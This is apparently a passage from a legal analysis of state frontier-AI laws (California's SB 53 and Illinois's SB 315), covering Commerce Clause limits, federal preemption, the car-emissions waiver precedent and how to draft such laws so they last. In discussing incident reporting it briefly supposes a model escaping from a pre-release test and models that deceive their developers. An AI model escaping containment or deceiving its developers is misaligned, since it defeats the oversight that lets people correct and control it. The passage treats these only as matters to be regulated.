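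The location of a developer's headquarters is a much weaker basis for state regulation than the work done there. California once required anyone selling a piece of fine art to pay the artist 5 percent of the price if the sale took place in California or the seller lived there. Artists sued Sotheby's, Christie's and eBay for unpaid royalties. In *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christies, Inc* (2015), the Ninth Circuit struck down the part about residence and kept the part about sales in California. The court imagined a Californian with a part-time apartment in New York who buys a sculpture there from a North Dakota artist and later sells it to a friend in New York. The law would have applied to that sale even though its only connection with California was the seller's home.

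In *Sam Francis*, Judge Stephen Reinhardt agreed that California could not impose duties on New York auction houses for sales outside the state, but he thought it could require its own residents to share their profits wherever they sold. His view would help California regulate a company based there for what it does elsewhere. The majority rejected that view, but its own rule is now less secure because it relied on *Healy*, one of the price cases that *Ross* later narrowed. The Ninth Circuit did not decide in *Flynt* whether *Sam Francis* is still good law, so trial judges in California must follow it for now.

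The table changes the facts of the example one at a time.

| Where the company operates | California's connection | Strength of California's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters, safety team and customers in California; training in Texas | Local decisions and local sales | Strongest |
| Everything moves to Texas, but the company still sells in California | Local sales | Good; the same as New York's |
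| The safety team stays in California, but the company stops selling there | Local decisions | Good under *Flynt*, though no court has tested it on AI |
| Only the headquarters address stays in California; staff, training and customers are elsewhere | Residence | Weak under *Sam Francis* |

The third row matters for models that a company uses only internally. A developer might give an unreleased model only to its own researchers in San Francisco. New York would have no customers to protect and, unless people there worked on the model, no conduct to regulate. The people using the model and the people responsible for controlling it would both be in California.

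California's position is also weaker when it regulates what happens to something after it leaves the state. In *Daniels Sharpsmart v. Smith* (2018), the Ninth Circuit ruled against a California requirement that companies incinerate medical waste from California even when they took it to a state that allowed other methods. A California rule on how the Texas data center must destroy used disks that hold model weights would face a similar objection, especially if a separate company ran the center. California could reply that a thief with those weights might harm Californians, whereas the court saw no sign that waste disposed of in another state affected California. That reply has some force, but the state would be safer regulating the developer's decision in San Francisco about which data centers to trust.

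### Whose voters decide

The objection to California's role is partly about democracy. Frazier told a House subcommittee that Americans elsewhere would be "under the thumbs of state legislators over which they have no control". In The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy*, he quotes a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act as saying it would "keep everyone in the city, state, country, and world safe". Frazier treats such statements as tacit admissions that legislators are trying to govern people outside their state. In *Adam Thierer Testimony*, Thierer (2025) told the same subcommittee that "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation". He wanted Congress to preempt state rules on frontier models, partly because state officials lack access to classified intelligence.

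Nobody seriously disputes that California has this influence, but there is disagreement over whether it is illegitimate. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts California and the federal government as the two jurisdictions best able to bind frontier developers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* calls the state a "test bed for frontier model governance".

California's defenders can answer that much of the burden falls inside the state. Judges worry about laws that burden outsiders, who cannot vote against them. The Supreme Court upheld Minnesota's ban on plastic milk containers in *Minnesota v. Clover Leaf Creamery* (1981), noting that the ban also hurt major businesses inside the state and calling their presence "a powerful safeguard against legislative abuse". California has more of that safeguard than New York or Illinois. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California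 AI safety bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The state then passed SB 53, a milder law that Anthropic supported.

California could even regulate too little, because people in other states who would benefit from its safety rules cannot vote there. Suppose a rule costs $100 million a year, nearly all of it in lost business and tax revenue in California, and reduces the expected damage from AI catastrophes by $500 million nationwide. Californians, who make up 12 percent of the population, might receive about $60 million of that benefit. A legislature that considered only its own residents would reject the rule, even though its national benefit is five times its cost.

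Those figures are invented, and the answer reverses if the burdens fall elsewhere. If a rule delayed a medical model by six months, most of the patients who had to wait would live outside California, and a company can pass its compliance costs on to customers everywhere. The political safeguard works best for rules that mainly burden developers, and much less well for a rule that withholds a useful product from the whole country. SB 53's reporting duties mainly burden developers, so Frazier's complaint has more force against laws California might pass later than against SB 53.

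Critics of California also disagree about what the harm is. The Center for Data Innovation's *California's AI Safety Law Gets More Wrong Than Right* (2025) argues that California cannot set a uniform national rule, because its companies must still obey the laws of every other state where they operate, and those states will copy the idea but not the details. New York and Illinois have since done roughly that. To the extent that differing state laws are the problem, other critics are wrong that California is dictating rules to the whole country.

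Frazier also makes a constitutional argument that, because the states are equally sovereign, a large economy should not give California more authority than Delaware has. Legally it doesn't, since Delaware could pass SB 53 word for word with the same legal force, though fewer companies would care about losing Delaware's customers. Justice Byron White gave another answer in *Commonwealth Edison*, which he called a "very troublesome case". He joined the majority because Congress, where every state has votes, could stop Montana at any time. People outside California can likewise ask their own members of Congress to override SB 53, though Congress has so far chosen not to.

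### California's special place in car emissions law

Congress has given California a special role before. In the early 1960s the state adopted the country's first limits on car exhaust, in response to smog over Los Angeles. Fu and Phillips-Robins recount that carmakers opposed the limits and then argued that California was a special case nobody else needed to follow. When New York and Pennsylvania began considering their own rules, the companies asked for a national standard. Congress authorized federal limits in 1965 and preempted state ones in 1967, but it let California seek a waiver.

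Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must grant the waiver unless it finds that California was arbitrary in judging its standards to be at least as protective overall as the federal ones, that California does not need them to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or that they fail certain federal requirements, such as giving carmakers enough time to comply. Since 1977 other states have been able to adopt California's standards if they copy them exactly, so carmakers face at most two sets of rules.

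Ohio and other states argued that this arrangement violated equal sovereignty. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected the claim in *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), holding that Congress may treat states differently when it regulates commerce. The Supreme Court declined to take up that question. If Congress wanted to let California alone keep its own frontier AI rules, *Ohio v. EPA* would be the main precedent supporting that exception.

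The reasons for the car waiver do not easily apply to AI. California got the waiver because it had unusually bad smog and had regulated first. Most of the carmakers were in Michigan. California has most of the AI developers but is no more exposed to a catastrophe than other states, so it could not plausibly claim "compelling and extraordinary conditions" in the same sense. It would have to argue that it regulated first and that its officials are close to the people they supervise. Congress could accept that argument, but it would create a new kind of exception.

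The waiver has also proved less secure than it looked. In 2025 Congress used the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority cancel a recent agency rule, against three waivers that the EPA had granted under President Biden. The most important covered California's plan to end sales of new gasoline-only cars by 2035. The Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, had concluded that the act did not apply because a waiver is not a "rule." The Senate still passed the resolution against that waiver 51–44, and Trump signed all three resolutions on June 12, 2025. The resolutions left the waiver provision in the Clean Air Act, but the review act forbids an agency to reissue a canceled rule in substantially the same form without new legislation.

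California and ten other states sued the same day. They argue that Congress could not use the review act's shortcut because each waiver was a decision about one state's application. The federal government's best defense may be the act's bar on judicial review of any "determination, finding, action, or omission" under it. The states can reply that this bar cannot protect a use of the act that the act never authorized. Still, both houses passed the resolutions and the president signed them, as with any ordinary statute, and a judge would be reluctant to set one aside because of how the Senate classified it.

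Two other disputes have narrowed California's options. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), the Supreme Court held 7–2 that fuel producers could challenge an earlier waiver, even though California's rules applied to carmakers, not to them. A similar waiver for AI might draw suits from chipmakers or data center companies. The other dispute is over a private agreement from 2023, in which truck manufacturers promised California that they would meet its standards even if the state lost its legal power to impose them. Four manufacturers sued in August 2025 to get out of the agreement, the Justice Department joined them, and a federal judge in Sacramento temporarily barred the state from enforcing it that autumn. California could seek similar promises from AI developers in case Congress preempts SB 53, but the truck agreement suggests that such promises might not outlast the state's authority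 to regulate.

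## Testing individual provisions and drafting them to last

A state legislator drafting a frontier AI bill today has to guess what Congress will do, because a future federal statute could void a provision that is lawful now. The table predicts how courts would treat eight provisions in four situations: federal law as it stands in December 2026; a federal minimum with a savings clause that preserves stricter state laws; a clause like the one in the June draft of the Great American AI Act, which would displace state laws "specifically regulating" model development; and exclusive federal regulation of AI safety, like that of nuclear power safety.

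"Stands" means the provision would survive both preemption and dormant Commerce Clause challenges. A strong prediction rests on clear statutory text or a controlling precedent, while a weak one could easily be wrong. Every prediction applies to a state that has a real connection to what it regulates, because the developer works or sells there, the employees work there, or the data center is there.

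| Provision | Federal law in December 2026 | Federal minimum with savings clause | Clause like the June draft's | Exclusive federal safety field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Stands (strong) | Stands (strong) | Displaced (strong) | Displaced (strong) |
| Incident reporting | Stands (strong) | Stands (strong) | Displaced for unreleased models only (weak) | Displaced (strong) |
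| Outside audit, as in Illinois | Stands (weak) | Stands (weak) | Displaced (strong) | Displaced (strong) |
| Whistleblower protection | Stands (strong) | Stands (strong) | Stands (weak) | Ban on retaliation stands (weak) |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Stands (weak) | Stands (weak) | Displaced (weak) | Displaced (strong) |
| State license to train | Stands (weak) | Stands (weak) | Displaced (strong) | Displaced (strong) |
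| Liability for harm under ordinary negligence law | Stands (strong) | Stands (strong) | Stands (strong) | Stands (weak) |
| Limit on data-center power use that covers all large customers | Stands (strong) | Stands (strong) | Stands (strong) | Stands (strong) |

The first column favors the states because no federal statute covers the subject and the Supreme Court refused in *Ross* to strike down a state law merely for changing what people do elsewhere. The weak predictions in that column concern the Commerce Clause, and a savings clause might not help with them. It protects a state law from preemption, but courts don't assume that Congress has also lifted the limits on burdening interstate commerce. New Hampshire relied on a savings clause in *New England Power* and still lost. Congress would have to say clearly that states may impose audits on developers in other states.

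In the second column, a state release ban would also face the argument that it conflicts with federal law if the federal agency approved individual models and the savings clause did not clearly cover state release rules.

Under the June draft's clause, states could not "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law specifically regulating development, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), so SB 53's earlier enactment would not protect its framework duty. The draft's definition of "development" ends at deployment, so the state probably could not require an incident report if a model escaped from a test before release, but probably could if the same model escaped a month after release. Companies often use a new model internally before they sell it, so the state could lose reports about the models it knows least about.

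State whistleblower protection is more likely to survive that clause because it regulates how a company treats its employees, not how it trains models. According to the sponsors' section-by-section summary, the draft itself banned retaliation against employees who report violations of federal AI law, with reinstatement and double back pay as remedies. A developer could argue that Congress meant this ban to replace state protection, but the preemption clause did not say so.

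The power limit is the safest provision, as long as it treats a data center like any other customer of the same size. The June draft left state electricity rules in place and called only for a report on federal rules that burden AI infrastructure. A state would have a weaker legal case if it tried to control connections to interstate transmission lines, which federal regulators oversee.

Disclosure rules also face First Amendment claims, which the table leaves out. Courts are lenient when a law makes a company state plain facts about its own product, and stricter when it demands opinions on contested subjects. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit applied the stricter standard to block parts of two California laws, one requiring social media companies to report how they handle hate speech and misinformation (*X Corp. v. Bonta*) and the other requiring businesses to assess how their online services might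 harm children (*NetChoice v. Bonta*). A notice that someone stole model weights states a plain fact, while a summary of catastrophic risk is closer to an opinion. In xAI's pending appeal over training data, California argues that disclosure serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. Moving the same duties into a federal statute would not avoid the problem, because the First Amendment also binds Congress.

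### The three hardest predictions

**A license to train, under current law.** No state can yet refuse, on safety grounds, to let a developer train a model. If a state created that power, no federal statute would override it, and states can normally license business carried on inside their borders.

The difficulty with a state licensing requirement is the size of the burden. If a model would earn $4 billion a year, a six-month wait for a license would cost its developer $2 billion in sales, a thousand times the $2 million assumed earlier for an annual audit. People in every state would also have to wait for the model. If two states claimed authority over the same training run, they could reach different decisions and subject the developer to the kind of inconsistent regulation that doomed Illinois's mudguard rule in *Bibb*. A licensing law would have the best chance of surviving if it included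 published safety criteria and a firm deadline for decisions. A law that let an official refuse a license for any reason would be hard to defend, especially if the refusals seemed to protect a local company.

**It is unclear whether a state could ban a model's release under a clause like the June draft's**, because two parts of the draft support opposite answers. Its definition of development, quoted by Bullock, includes "evaluating and deciding, prior to deployment," whether a model meets safety thresholds. But in McGuireWoods' paraphrase, the draft exempts state laws on activities "upon or after deployment," including distribution and offering. Releasing a model is the moment of deployment, so a state could argue that its ban regulates only the offering.

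The developer would answer that it can obey the ban only by first testing the model and judging its safety, activities the definition names. It would cite *National Meat*, in which a sales ban failed because it in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated. The developer's argument is slightly stronger, mainly because a rule against "unreasonably dangerous" models is itself a safety threshold for deployment. The state could improve its position by prohibiting a result, such as offering residents a model that gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent, without requiring anyone to test or certify the model first.

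If frontier AI safety becomes an exclusively federal field, ordinary negligence claims should still survive under *Silkwood*. This prediction is weak because an AI statute might lack the legislative history that the Court relied on in that case, and a court might require plaintiffs to prove a breach of a federal standard, as in *TMI*.

A new state statute that made only frontier developers liable for catastrophic harm, even without negligence, would be much less secure. *Silkwood* protected long-established tort law that applied to everyone. A special statute written to make AI companies more cautious would have a safety purpose, and a developer would argue that it resembles the state safety regulations that are preempted when a field is exclusively federal.

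### The Illinois audit and a San Francisco developer

A hypothetical company has its safety team in San Francisco and its training site in Texas. It has no office in Illinois but sells subscriptions to people in Chicago. It has trained one model with 3 × 10^26 operations, and its annual revenue passes $500 million for the first time in 2028.

The starting date comes from the text of SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The audit duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The revenue test looks at the previous calendar year, so this company qualifies on January 1, 2029, and its audit duty begins on April 1. (The text also helps with the law firms' disagreement about the other duties. It delays the framework duty until 2028 but sets no later date for release reports, which therefore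 begin in 2027. The version with these dates passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists no House amendments that could have changed them.)

Illinois must then show that the law covers the company, though developers seldom publish how much computing power they use. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only publicly known large frontier developer, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. But the Illinois act also forbids large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, and a company that files one in effect concedes that it is covered.

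The company's first real argument is that the filing requirement applies to models that a developer develops, deploys or operates "in whole or in part in this State", while the audit provision contains no such phrase. Under *Avery*, that omission helps the company because its safety records and staff are in California. But the attorney general's reading, that the audit is a condition of selling to people in Chicago, is more persuasive. Illinois has no leading frontier developer, so the audit would apply to almost nobody on the company's reading.

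No federal statute displaces the audit, and under *Garcia* the president's opposition to state AI laws is not a substitute for one. A conflict could still arise over secret information. The company must show the auditor unredacted documents, but it can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes, and it can redact the published report to comply with federal law. A conflict would therefore arise only if a valid federal order barred the company from showing the auditor something the act entitles the auditor to see, and the order would displace the duty only for that material.

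The Commerce Clause challenge is more serious. The act does not discriminate against out-of-state companies, but *Legato* still binds trial judges in Illinois. The company would compare the audit to the security-firm rules at issue in that case, which Indiana imposed on out-of-state e-cigarette makers.

Illinois's best answer is that it lets the company decide how to build and guard a model. The auditor checks whether the company has kept the promises in a framework that it wrote and published to its customers, some of whom live in Illinois. The company can choose any competent auditor from any state, so long as neither has a financial interest in the other. *Ross* also makes *Legato* harder to extend to a new subject.

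If the company turned to Pike balancing, it would argue that the audit adds little to what California already requires. Illinois could respond by citing Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The group, which wants stronger AI rules, points out that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions. An audit provides that check, but the auditor examines compliance only with the section on frameworks, release reports and related statements. The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is in a different section, so a company could miss it repeatedly and still get a clean audit.

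The burden could grow if other states copied Illinois. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the think tank CSIS, reports that a Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, would also require outside evaluation. One audit might satisfy both states, but if their rules for auditors were incompatible, the company's Commerce Clause claim would be much stronger.

A court would probably uphold the audit requirement, and *Legato* is the main reason to doubt it. If the company lost but still refused the audit, the penalties might not make it comply at first. The duty to publish an audit report begins only when the company receives one, so refusing the audit would probably count as only one violation a year. The maximum penalty is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. Two years of refusal would cost at most $4 million, the same as two audits at the hypothetical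 price of $2 million each. From the third year, refusing could cost more than complying.

### Drafting choices and their costs

Drafters can remove one of the company's best arguments by writing a connection with the state into every duty. The audit requirement could apply, for example, to any large developer that develops a frontier model in Illinois or offers one to people there. SB 53 also lacks such language. The drawback is that an Illinois law written this way would not cover a model that a company trains and uses only in Texas, however dangerous the model was. Drafters can also define the connection too broadly. xAI attacked Colorado's AI act for covering any system that affected a single resident. A law that applied to every company with its headquarters in the state, wherever it did the work, would rest on the weak kind of connection that failed in *Sam Francis*.

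**Legislative findings.** A statute's findings can help a state now and hurt it later. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) describes the risk of AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, which supports the presumption against preemption. But its findings mention Californians only once, as people who will benefit from AI. Pike balancing counts local benefits, so a finding about the exposure of the state's own hospitals or water systems to cyberattack would have been useful. SB 315 has no findings.

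If AI safety became an exclusively federal field, the same findings would count against the state. Replacing them with findings about jobs and property values would still be a poor choice for a provision requiring a safety framework or an audit, because the state would give up useful evidence under current law and, judging by the nuclear cases, gain almost nothing if the field did become federal.

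Economic findings make sense only when the law really has an economic purpose, and even then a sponsor can undermine them. For example, a bill might delay power connections for AI training sites and include findings about household electricity prices. During the debate, its sponsor says, "We can't regulate the models, so we'll starve them of power." A developer would quote that sentence in its complaint. The speech alone might not defeat the law, since the judge in *Holtec* accepted New York's economic purpose even though a sponsor's earlier bill had cited health risks. But this bill applies only to AI sites, which fits the speech better than the findings. The speech would matter much less if the bill also applied to steel mills and every other large power customer.

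Coaching a bill's sponsors to avoid mentioning safety can weaken the state's case. In *Shumlin*, Vermont legislators' search for another word for safety became evidence against the state. It is better to put electricity and model safety in separate bills, each with its own evidence, although the state then can't use the electricity bill to extract safety promises from developers.

A severability clause only lets a court keep the valid parts of a law, so those parts must be able to work alone. California's whistleblower rules probably can, because they are in the Labor Code and have their own definition of catastrophic risk, which covers foundation models of any size. An employee of a frontier developer can therefore report a danger from a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. If federal law displaced the framework and incident duties, these protections could continue, though reports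 about violations of the displaced duties would no longer serve a purpose.

Illinois's audit requirement depends much more on the rest of its act. Without the framework duty, the auditor would have little to check except release reports and a few public statements. A drafter could make the audit work without that duty by defining separately what the auditor checks, for instance the accuracy of everything the company tells customers about safety. That would make the statute longer and might require auditors to do the same work twice.

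SB 53 also provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. This clause adds nothing, because a court would reach the same result without it. A similar clause did not save New York's law on discharges into the Hudson. A riskier exception for the state provides that SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract" between a federal agency and a frontier developer. An agency that buys a model could write a secrecy term that overrides California's reporting duty, even though the agency's policy alone could not preempt state law. An exception limited to classified work would protect the government's legitimate secrets while overriding state law in fewer cases.

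**Accepting federal compliance.** A state can reduce duplication by treating compliance with an equivalent federal rule as compliance with its own. SB 53 allows this for incident reports. California's Office of Emergency Services can issue rules designating federal laws, regulations or guidance documents whose reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than," the state's. Each must also be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, but it need not require any report to California.

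A developer then tells the office that it intends to follow the federal rule. From that point, the developer is "deemed in compliance with this section to the extent that" it meets the federal standard. If it falls short of that standard, it violates California law. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal rule stops meeting the conditions. Because guidance documents qualify, a nonbinding federal guideline could become enforceable in California against a company that chose to rely on it.

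Accepting compliance with an equivalent federal rule makes a claim of conflict or excessive burden harder to prove, but the state gives up some control over its own rule. For example, California would have to decide whether the June draft's incident rule was equivalent to its own, even though the draft left out models that deceive their developers. If California accepted the federal rule, it might stop receiving reports of deception.

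Illinois offers developers broader relief than California but sets stricter conditions. A developer that follows a designated federal rule can satisfy the whole Illinois act, whereas California's mechanism covers only incident reporting. But the federal rule must require outside audits at least as rigorous as the state's, as Davis Wright Tremaine noted. The June draft called for audits every six months, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, while Illinois requires one a year. Illinois could probably not designate the federal rule if Congress enacted those audits and the draft's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents without preempting state law, because Illinois's own deadline is 72 hours. Developers would then have to undergo both sets of audits, even though the federal ones would be more frequent, because the incident deadlines differ. A drafter can avoid this by comparing federal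 and state law one duty at a time.

Equivalence would not protect a state duty from preemption if Congress took exclusive control of the field. California would then be penalizing a company for breaking a federal safety rule, much as Arizona tried to punish people for breaking federal registration rules.

**Generally applicable law.** Laws that do not single out AI are the most likely to last, since nearly every preemption proposal exempts them. Illinois's Whistleblower Act already protects an employee in any industry who reports a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety to a government agency, even if the employer has broken no law. Bullock considers this protection crucial because lawful AI development could still create serious risks. California's general whistleblower statute mainly protects reports of lawbreaking. If the state added Illinois's language, an engineer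 in San Francisco would keep some protection even if Congress displaced SB 53. The change would also burden employers with no connection to AI, who could be expected to oppose it.

General law is less useful for preventing harm. It does not require developers to publish their safety thresholds or report near misses to the state, and courts usually apply it after someone has suffered a loss. In November, advocacy groups sued five AI companies to halt further development (LAist, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). They are trying to use general law earlier, but even they must show a loss of money or property.

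*Kindred* suggests that a law labeled "generally applicable" can also fail to qualify as one if hardly anyone except AI developers has to comply. A duty on "any business that spends more than $100 million on a single computing project" would probably not qualify if it covered six AI companies and one weather-forecasting firm. Lowering the figure to $1 million would make the law more general, but it would then also regulate banks, film studios and universities that pose no comparable danger.
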